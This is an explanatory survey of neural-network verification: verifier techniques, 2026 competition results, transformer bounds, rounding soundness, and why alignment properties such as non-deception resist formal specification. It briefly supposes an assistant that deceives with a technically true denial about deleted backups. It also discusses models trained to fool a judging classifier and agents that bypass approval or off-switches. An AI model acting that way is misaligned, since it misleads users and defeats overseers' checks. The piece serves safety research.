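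The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lines that the verifier draws below each ReLU. Take the two-unit network again, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(z), so using the same slope for both units gives

y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, while a slope of 0 gives the true minimum, 0. In a large network the best slope differs from unit to unit, and α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. A poor search can't make the result false, because every permitted slope gives a correct bound.

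The β refers to how the verifier uses its own splits. In the branch where both units are active, y = 2x₁, and the limits on x₁ alone give y ≥ −2. But this branch contains only inputs for which x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least zero. Subtracting positive multiples of them can only lower y, so

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

for any β₁ and β₂ that are zero or more. Setting both to 1 makes the right-hand side 0, and the bound rises from −2 to 0. The verifier can tune β₁ and β₂ by gradient ascent too, so it doesn't need to solve a separate linear program for every branch.

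Cutting planes let a verifier use what it has proved in one branch when it searches the others. In the mixed-integer encoding, each unit has a switch a that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. If the verifier has shown that no violation can occur while unit 3 is active and unit 7 is inactive, it can add the constraint a₃ ≤ a₇ to every other branch. A later addition, Clip-and-Verify, removes the parts of a branch that the bounds have already settled. According to the tool's developers, quoted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), this can more than halve the time needed to verify that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

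Verifiers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds or less.

### The 2026 competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each *instance* consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and each *benchmark* is a set of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, even if it left many instances unsolved.

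Thirteen tools competed in 2026. Their developers voted 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances, into the regular track, and the other six, with 245 instances, formed the extended track. α,β-CROWN won both, as it had won the year before. It settled all 245 extended instances. In the regular track it settled 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A single benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers accounts for 1,080 of the regular instances, and without it the share settled falls to 91 per cent.

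Some of the instances are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that looks for a counterexample and then tries to bound the output without splitting, settled 46 per cent of all instances. It settled most of these by finding counterexamples and proved only 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN.

Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle, 190 came from five benchmarks of image classifiers. One of these benchmarks shows the current limit for networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, trained six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties for up to 1,000 seconds each, which left about 5 per cent undecided. Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the benchmark, ranging from ones settled quickly to some that had run out of time. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 63 per cent of them, and PyRAT, which came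 third overall, settled 27 per cent.

Undecided cases can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is safer. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, one network in this benchmark had certificates for 66.0 per cent of the test images, with 6.6 per cent undecided. A wider version labelled more unaltered images correctly but had certificates for only 60.3 per cent, with 14.3 per cent undecided. The true share of images that withstand such changes could therefore be from about 66 to 73 per cent for the narrower network and from about 60 to 75 per cent for the wider one.

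Progress on larger pixel changes has been slow. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues certified the right label for 32 per cent of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The better of Kaulen's two networks for that setting, which he describes as state of the art, reached 35.5 per cent.

Vibecheck came second in the regular track with 2,278.6 points out of a possible 2,400, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the established techniques with a GPU solver for branch and bound that they say may be new. It settled 92 per cent of the regular instances, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Writing a first-rate verifier evidently takes much less human labour than it used to. But most of the benchmarks that were hard for Vibecheck were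 also hard for α,β-CROWN, which suggests that a shortage of programmers isn't the main remaining obstacle.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the regular benchmarks, from the figures of Ladner and colleagues.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Proved | Counterexamples | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
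| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
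| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG-16, has 18 specifications, which range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. The competition report doesn't state how many inputs each one varies or by how much. If only one pixel varies, the change reaches nine of the 50,176 positions in the network's first layer. It spreads further in later layers, but everything that varies there still depends on at most three numbers, the pixel's colour values. Proving a property for that one pixel is therefore a much smaller problem than the parameter count suggests.

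The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights, but many of those are zero and only two inputs vary. A verifier can therefore cut the square of possible inputs into small pieces and bound the network's output on each. Dividing both ranges into 100 parts gives 10,000 pieces, whereas halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give more than 10⁹²⁴. Another benchmark, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, tests whether a robot's classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

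Small networks can also be hard. One benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, with 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of the true properties, and no other tool proved any. A further benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. One way to do this is to replace an always-active unit, which outputs its input z, with

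ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c.

This also equals z, but if c lies within the range of z, the signs of both new units are undecided. The network computes the same function, but the verifier has more cases to check.

Most of these specifications cover a small region around one input. A benchmark of control tasks comes closer to the guarantee Christiano wanted, because its properties must hold in every state within the system's limits. Three tools settled all 12 of its instances. But each system's state has only two to six numbers, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

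The vision transformers are the most relevant to language models. They have only two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. Each of the 3,072 pixel values may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in brightness. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 123 of 200 instances. The share would differ for ordinary images, because the team had excluded instances that a basic method could verify easily and instances for which an attack had found a counterexample.

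One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties hold, but there is reason to doubt this result. ACT came tenth overall. It proved only one of 50 true properties in a benchmark of logic puzzles, and the organisers recorded ten errors in its answers to other benchmarks. As the developers of α,β-CROWN warn, the 200-property benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because it contains few if any properties known to be false and a tool that answered "holds" every time could get a perfect score.

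### How attention loosens the bounds

An ordinary layer multiplies numbers that depend on the input by fixed weights. In a transformer, *attention* also multiplies such numbers by each other. The input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. The *softmax* function turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(sⱼ) by the sum of all the exponentials. The network then uses these weights to average the tokens' values.

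The first loss of precision comes from multiplying queries by keys. Suppose one entry q of a query and one entry k of a key both lie between −1 and 1. A verifier that uses linear bounds needs a plane that is never below qk over these ranges. One such plane is q − k + 1, which exceeds qk by (1 + q)(1 − k). At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1 but the plane gives 3, an error of 4. If both ranges double, the largest error quadruples to 16. For the line above a ReLU, doubling the range only doubles the largest error.

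The mirror-image plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner but equally bad at the opposite one. Earlier work always used the same one of the two. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them. If P₁ and P₂ are the two planes, the lower of them at each point is

P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂).

The only nonlinear part of this expression is a ReLU, which verifiers can already handle. Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α, as in α,β-CROWN, gives the first plane when α = 0, the second when α = 1, and a mixture of the two for values in between. The verifier can then search for the best mixture for each product.

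The softmax loosens the bounds further because every weight depends on every score. Take two tokens with values 0 and 1, whose scores both lie between −1 and 1. The output is exp(s₂)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), which is about 0.12 if s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, and about 0.88 if the scores are swapped. If both scores depend on the same pixel and are always equal, the true output is always one half. A verifier that stores only a separate range for each score still has to allow for everything from 0.12 to 0.88.

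Most methods lose even more, because they replace the softmax with a general-purpose approximation. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) showed how to avoid that part of the loss. The verifier needs the lowest possible value of a weighted sum c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K, where the aⱼ are the softmax weights and the cⱼ are fixed numbers. The paper proves that this minimum always occurs with each score at one end of its range. If the tokens are sorted from lowest to highest cⱼ, the first m have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, for some m. The verifier therefore has to try only K + 1 combinations, which is 50 for a sequence of 49 tokens instead of 2⁴⁹.

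They also proved that no sound method can give a tighter bound using only the cⱼ and the separate ranges of the scores. Any remaining looseness comes from information the verifier has already discarded, such as which scores rise and fall together.

The improvement was large on easy problems. For single-attention-layer classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 tokens and allowing changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20 to 78 per cent. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1 to only 1.2 per cent. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared the method with branch and bound on some small attention layers. In one setting, branch and bound certified half of the instances when given ten minutes for each, while the new bound certified 62.5 per cent in less than a tenth of a second each. So splitting into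 cases, which had helped greatly with ReLU networks, did not make up for loose softmax bounds here.

The new method certified fewer cases as sequences grew longer. On artificial attention problems with changes of up to 0.02, the share certified fell from 18 per cent with four tokens to 5 per cent with eight, less than 1 per cent with 16 and none with 32 or more. Loose bounds do not explain all of this decline, because the longer problems were also closer to failing. The average margin left under the strongest attack shrank from about 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128.

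Looseness also grows with depth, because the ranges that leave one layer become the starting ranges for the next. If they are too wide, the errors in the next layer's products grow faster than the ranges, and the bounds on the softmax then have to cover scores that no real input produces. Liu, Zhang and Zhao measured this on models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They let the numbers representing one word vary and looked for the largest change they could certify. Their bounds did about as well as the older ones with one layer, but in the best cases they certified changes 3.6 times as large with six layers and 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT, a small published language model with four layers. Only the bounds on products differed between the two methods, so the widening gap is good evidence that errors in those bounds accumulate. However, a simpler version of their method sometimes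 did worse than the old one.

### The distance to frontier language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. It has 96 layers and processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time, whereas the vision transformers divide an image into 4 or 16 patches. Developers have mostly not published the sizes of later frontier models.

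Hardware explains part of this gap. The most powerful machines in the competition had one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold GPT-3's weights. Bigger machines would help with that, but they wouldn't tighten the bounds. If each layer made the ranges another 1.5 times too wide, they would be 11 times too wide after six layers and about 8 × 10¹⁶ times too wide after 96. Real bounds wouldn't grow so regularly, since a softmax can't produce an average outside the range of its values, but they would stop being informative long before the last layer.

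A guarantee against catastrophic behaviour would also have to cover every text a model might read, whereas the experiments of Liu, Zhang and Zhao vary a single word slightly and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A method that can only run the model would in the worst case have to try them all. Verifiers that examine the weights can avoid this, but they need a compact mathematical description of the set of inputs, and "all texts of up to 20 tokens" doesn't form a convenient region like the box of pixel values around a photograph.

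One response is to train the model so that its output can't change quickly anywhere, which makes the output easier to bound. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this suits transformers badly, because the limits for the separate layers multiply into a very pessimistic limit for the whole model. They add that it prevents attention from concentrating sharply on a few tokens, which many tasks require. They propose approximating a transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that existing methods can analyse. So far they have described this for a single layer, and the construction requires running the model on every pair of texts up to some length. Even for texts of two tokens, that means a table with 2.5 billion rows.

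Another response is to verify something smaller, such as the sentence classifiers in the competition. A large model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units then sorts these lists into two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks that the small network gives the same answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The benchmark's designers suggest using such networks as filters for larger systems. But the proof does not cover the large model, which could still place a new paraphrase outside the box.

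In 2026 the NeuralSAT team, whose tool came fourth in the competition, released a paper on ZonoGPT, a method intended as a step towards verifying large GPT models. No benchmark in the competition contained a language model that generates text. For such models, researchers have mostly turned to guarantees based on sampling or to checks on the system around the model.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

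A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step. Rounding also means that the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers in every layer, and different machines may add them in different orders.

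Rounding also affects the verifier. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that their method is sound in exact arithmetic, but they ran most of their experiments in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say that it remains sound despite rounding when it runs on ordinary processors, which requires rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down.

Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that if a property held for the specified inputs but failed slightly outside them, one tool could prove it, another could refute it, and both would be right. Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001,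 the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

This seems to have happened in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported that 34 of the 50 properties hold, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property had both a "proof" and a "counterexample". None of the three tools lost points. In such a borderline case, whether the property holds may depend on the software that runs the network.

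An answer counted as correct in the competition is not always a proof. Anyone can test a reported counterexample by running the network, but if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers normally find out only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the organisers counted 204 of them as correct and recorded only two errors for the tool.

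To catch unsound tools, some benchmarks contain properties whose answers the designers know in advance. One encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks, using the method from the proof that verification is NP-complete. Another, SoundnessBench, contains networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, and its only error in the regular track was on this benchmark. NeuralSAT made eight errors there and 86 on the sentence classifiers. The published totals don't separate false proofs from counterexamples that failed the organisers' test, so we can't tell from them how many of these errors would have been dangerous.

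*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses the gap between the mathematical network and its implementation more directly. It provides 912 test cases, again with known answers, that are complete C programs ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. A tool that verifies one of these programs has to analyze the code that will run, including its rounding.

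A more general safeguard is to have the verifier output a proof that a simpler program can check. In the two-unit network, suppose both units are active, so y = 2x₁, and consider the claim that y never reaches 2.5. A violation would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1. Doubling the second inequality gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. By Farkas' lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them produces a contradiction like this. The checker only has to multiply and add, using the multipliers the verifier found for every branch. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker inside a theorem prover, for proofs from Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

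The competition's organisers eventually want to require proofs of this kind from every tool. People would then no longer have to trust a verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They would still need to show that the inequalities describe the network as it actually runs.

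## Why acceptable behaviour resists formal specification

Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need a specification. Engineers can write one in a few lines for a collision-avoidance network, but nobody has managed to write one for a property such as "never deceives the user". That would require defining which outputs count as deceptive and which inputs the guarantee covers, both of which are hard.

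### From inequalities to deception

Most verifiers are built for properties like the collision-avoidance ones, which specify a range for each input and linear inequalities between the outputs, and can combine several such conditions with "and" and "or". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticises the standard language used to write these properties. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verification competition introduced a new version of the language in 2026 that also allows nonlinear arithmetic and properties involving several networks.

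A richer specification language helps people who already know what they want to require. *Vancomycert* (2026) presents a drug-delivery system whose specification uses clinical quantities instead of the rescaled numbers the network receives, and software translates the specification for the verifier. This works because the rescaling follows a known formula, but no one has a formula for "deceives".

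A formal rule against deception might forbid false statements. This would require a list of all the relevant facts and would rule out fiction and honest mistakes, yet it would still permit deception by true statements. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it deleted the backups, and it answers that it has not opened the backup folder today. If it deleted them yesterday, the answer is true but deceptive. The rule's author could add a clause for this case, but there are many other ways to mislead someone, and a proof would cover only those written into the rule.

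Hand-written rules fail even for concepts much simpler than acceptable behaviour. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, discuss the requirement that a self-driving car brake when a stop sign comes into view. Writing this as a condition on pixels would require describing every possible position, shape and orientation of a stop sign. They point out that anyone who could do this would not need machine learning, because the description could serve as the detector. Similarly, a usable formula for deceptive answers would itself work as a perfect lie detector.

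### A learned judge

Xie and colleagues' solution is to train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and use it in the specification:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The verifier then encodes both networks and searches for an image on which g detects a stop sign and f does not brake. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks, using a modified version of an existing verifier. In one test, the property required a classifier to output a label whenever the specification network trained to detect that label did so. For handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every run except one that ran out of time. For traffic signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, it proved the property for every network, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the low resolution. Such a proof is also easier if g seldom answers "yes", and if g never does, the property holds whatever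 f does.

The same method could in principle apply to deception. Let C be a classifier that reads a prompt and an answer and either approves or rejects the answer. A successful proof would show that

for every prompt x, C approves the answer f(x).

A proof that a classifier approves every answer a model gives does not show that the model is never deceptive, because the classifier may approve some deceptive answers. The proof remains valid even if the model gives one of them. High accuracy on test data does not rule this out, since the model's answers may be quite different from those in the test data. Leike and colleagues warned that training the model to pass verification may even favour answers that fool the classifier. Redwood's injury classifier, for example, accepted a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. A story-writing model could be proved to produce only sentences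 this classifier accepts and still write that one.

Verifying C first would require a definition of deception, which is what C was meant to replace. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably giving it a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors and are less likely to miss the same stop sign. If both do miss one, perhaps because snow covers it, the property holds for that image and the car drives on. False alarms from the specification network are safer, because they only make the requirement stricter. Developers could therefore make C reject anything doubtful, but f would then have to avoid many harmless answers too.

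If C's approval is the standard, there is also a much simpler way to guarantee it. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest running the judge on every output and replacing any rejected answer with one the judge is known to approve, such as a refusal. Every answer then passes, however large f is, without anyone verifying f. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A proof about f would avoid the replacements and save the time needed to run C on each answer, which could be valuable if C is as slow as the overseer model that Christiano proposed to use as a specification. But the proof would not make the answers any safer than this filter does.

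A specification could also judge an answer by its consequences. "Nobody dies as a result" is easier to state than "the answer is not deceptive", but the verifier then needs a world model, a mathematical description of what each output would cause. The equations of motion may be enough for a drone's controller, but the world model for an assistant that gives advice would have to predict what people do after reading its answers. Several later safety frameworks rely on world models, and their guarantees depend on the accuracy of those models.

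### Which inputs to cover

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof can cover many prompts at once, but it needs a compact description of the ones it covers, and nobody has such a description of the prompts people might send to an assistant.

Researchers often start from known examples instead. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a verifier can draw a small box around the lists for a known prompt and prove something about the model's output for every point in the box. If the box is too small to include the list for any other token, it contains only one real prompt, and the proof establishes no more about real text than running the model once on that prompt would. Even if each box contained a million prompts, covering all prompts of 100 tokens would take at least 10⁴⁶⁴ boxes.

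A very large region has the opposite problem of including points that correspond to nothing real, where the property may fail. Xie and colleagues tried to exclude unrealistic images with an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reproduce its input. Autoencoders tend to reproduce unfamiliar images badly, so the specification required the classifier to be confident of its label only on images that this one reproduced within a set error. The verifier found counterexamples for every network, although none had been trained to satisfy the property. This approach also makes the set of covered inputs depend on a learned model, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a real but unusual image if the autoencoder reproduces it badly.

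### Sentences and the embedding gap

In *NLP Verification*, a 2024 paper on natural language processing, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues measured how well such regions match the meaning of text. They studied classifiers like those in the verification competition, which sort sentences by their *embeddings*, the lists of 30 numbers that represent them. Sentences with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. One classifier had to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, since new laws may require chatbots to answer these truthfully. Another had to recognise medical questions, so that a chatbot could avoid giving dangerous advice.

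The verifier works on regions of numbers, but the requirement concerns what sentences mean. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. They measured it by making many altered versions of the original questions, for example by adding typos or dropping or repeating words, and counting how many had embeddings inside the regions. The table shows the results for an ordinarily trained classifier and ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier.

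| Region around each question | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: altered versions inside a region | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: altered versions inside a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, each number may change by 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, each number may change by 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around the question and reworded versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

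The verifier produced many proofs for the small cubes, but for medical questions those cubes contained just 10 of the 11,209 altered versions. Making the cubes ten times as wide brought in many more sentences, but it also multiplied their volume by 10³⁰, because there are 30 dimensions, and the verifier could then prove almost nothing.

The boxes in the last row follow meaning more closely. To make each one, Casadio and colleagues reworded a question several times, embedded all the versions and drew a box around them, rotated to fit more tightly. These boxes had about the same volume as the larger cubes, but for the robot questions the verifier proved more of them and they contained more of the altered questions. The team then trained the classifier on the worst points an attack could find in such boxes and switched to Marabou, a complete verifier. Together, these changes raised the share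 of boxes proved to 45 per cent for robot questions and 82 per cent for medical ones.

A second study added rewordings by the chatbot Vicuna and counted only the sentences that fell inside verified boxes. In its best setup, these boxes contained 71 per cent of the altered medical questions but only 22 per cent of the altered robot questions. The proofs don't cover the remaining sentences, though the classifier may label many of them correctly.

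A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?", fell into one of the boxes for robot questions. If the verifier has certified that box, the classifier will provably treat the sentence as a question about robots, even though it isn't one. Casadio and colleagues found such errors in at most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes and in none of the medical ones. This is encouraging, but they could check only the sentences they had generated, so the evidence that the boxes have the right meaning comes from testing. How much an error matters also depends on what the classifier is for. A filter that wrongly flags a harmless sentence causes some inconvenience, while one that certifies a region as safe could let a dangerous sentence through.

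The rewordings that define a box can be wrong too. Vicuna turned "Where did my period go??" into a sentence about having "misplaced my period". Two people each checked 50 of its reworded robot questions. One judged that 78 per cent still had the right label and the other 70 per cent, and they often disagreed about which ones. If people can't agree on whether a sentence asks about being a robot, no box will satisfy them all.

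The verification competition adopted this task as its safeNLP benchmark in 2024. α,β-CROWN settled every instance in 2026, so verifier speed is no longer the obstacle for classifiers of this size. But each counterexample is a list of numbers that usually can't be turned back into a sentence, so it may be a failure that no user could ever trigger.

Researchers who work with images make similar substitutions. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) considers the requirement that a controller always predict a right turn if the image indicates one. The verifier checks this requirement for every point in a *polytope*, a region with flat sides, in the input space of a combined network. The proof gives the intended guarantee only if this region contains all the images that indicate a right turn.

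### What no algorithm can decide

Some researchers argue that proving alignment is impossible in principle. Melo and colleagues assume that a computable test for acceptable outputs already exists, and show that no program can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs pass the test. If such a program, V, existed, someone could write a system that runs V on its own code. The system would give an unacceptable answer if V classified it as aligned, and only acceptable answers otherwise. V would therefore be wrong about this system.

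The argument rests on Rice's theorem and, like the theorem, concerns arbitrary programs, not a fixed network that passes its input through its layers once. Melo and colleagues point out that if such a network's input has L bits, someone could in principle run the network and the judge on all 2ᴸ inputs. Developers can also build systems from parts whose properties they have proved. The self-contradicting system is not an obstacle here, because a network too small to contain its own verifier can't run that verifier.

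Agents can make the problem undecidable again, because an agent may call a model repeatedly without ever finishing, and a judge that examines one answer at a time doesn't cover the whole process. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system to stop. This makes the system's properties decidable, though deciding them may still take too much computation, and it prevents the agent from completing tasks that run longer than the counter allows.

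Similar results hold for transformers, the architecture that language models use. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder, a network that reads a whole sequence at once, accepts any input at all. The problem is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable if the network uses numbers of a fixed width, as real computers do, but in some cases it is still NEXPTIME-hard. Computer scientists have proved that no fast general method exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, which they have not proved for NP-complete problems.

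Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting systems to finite computers makes alignment decidable only for one system at a time. Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true in all finite structures, so no general method covers every finite computer. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a self-rewriting system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

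Developers don't need to accept a conclusion this strong. They need a proof for the network they have built and another for its next version, not one method that works for every possible system. A system that rewrites itself could reject any change that comes without a proof, though it would lose some safe changes whose proofs are too hard to find. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such safeguards exist but argues that they sacrifice generality, speed or certainty. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may be impractical.

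Undecidability therefore rules out a universal verifier, and one that could predict the effect of every self-modification. For a fixed network with limits on input length and number of steps, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which better algorithms or networks designed for verification can reduce in particular cases. The lack of a formal definition of deception is a different kind of obstacle. No theorem shows that a good definition can't exist, but a proof starts from a formal statement and can't establish that the statement matches what people mean. People have to judge that themselves, however much computing power they have.

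### A small set of values

Another response is to specify less. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to define corrigibility instead of everything that people care about. Part of the motivation is a related result on the cost of agreement. In that model, N agents, which may be people or AI systems, exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives. Even if they have unlimited computing power, the worst case requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

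MN² log(1/ε),

where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. Doubling the number of values therefore doubles this minimum. Under further assumptions, the minimum also grows with the number of states of the world that matter to the objectives, and 100 yes-or-no facts are enough to produce about 10³⁰ states. These are costs in the worst case, so they don't show that agreement is impossible. A model trained on human writing may also have acquired much of the information already.

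Nayebi gives the agent five goals in order of priority: deferring to a person, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. In the simplest version, the agent can act at once, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the agent off. The weights α₁ to α₅ enforce the priorities. Waiting scores 1 for deference and acting at once scores −1, a difference of 2α₁. Nayebi requires that

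2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅,

where B is the largest value the task can have, positive or negative. The right-hand side is the most that the agent could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task by acting without approval. The agent's best policy is therefore always to wait.

Nayebi also defines truthfulness exactly. The agent's messages belong to a finite formal language, and each message has a list of the situations in which it is true. The agent scores 1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise. This would suit a robot that can report only things like "the door is open" or "the battery is low". For an assistant that writes English, someone would have to supply such a list for every sentence. Nayebi relies on the fourth goal to block statements that are true but mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. That goal penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other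 aims, so whether it penalises a particular harm depends on which aims the designers chose and on the agent's model of the world.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over several rounds. An agent with discount factor γ values a reward in the next round at γ times the same reward now. The theorem for several rounds requires each safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of the margins is at most α₄, and S is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent is almost as short-sighted as the myopic models that Hubinger considered. Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the goals, but the bound on the chance of failure multiplies these errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. After ten rounds this factor is more than 400 million,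 so the agent would have to learn the goals almost perfectly for the bound to be informative.

These theorems describe an agent that pursues the five goals, so applying them to a particular trained network would still require showing that it pursues those goals. Nayebi notes that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide for every agent, including agents that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

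As a practical alternative, Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps, and states that a fast randomised procedure can determine whether the probability of a violation within them is zero. If this were literally true, the procedure could also quickly solve the 3-SAT puzzles used to show that verification is NP-complete. Suppose the environment picks random true and false values for a puzzle with 100 variables, and the agent misbehaves only when those values solve it. The probability of misbehaviour is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the puzzle has exactly one solution and zero if it has none. No feasible number of trial runs could distinguish these two cases. Randomised checks like this can detect common failures and estimate how often they occur, but they can't rule out rare ones.

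## 2022 to 2026: estimates and partial proofs in place of full verification

Some researchers responded to these obstacles by seeking results weaker than a proof about every input. ARC, the research centre Christiano founded, tried to estimate how often a model fails without needing to observe a failure. Others proved bounds on a model's average accuracy, or used tests to bound its failure rate with a stated confidence.

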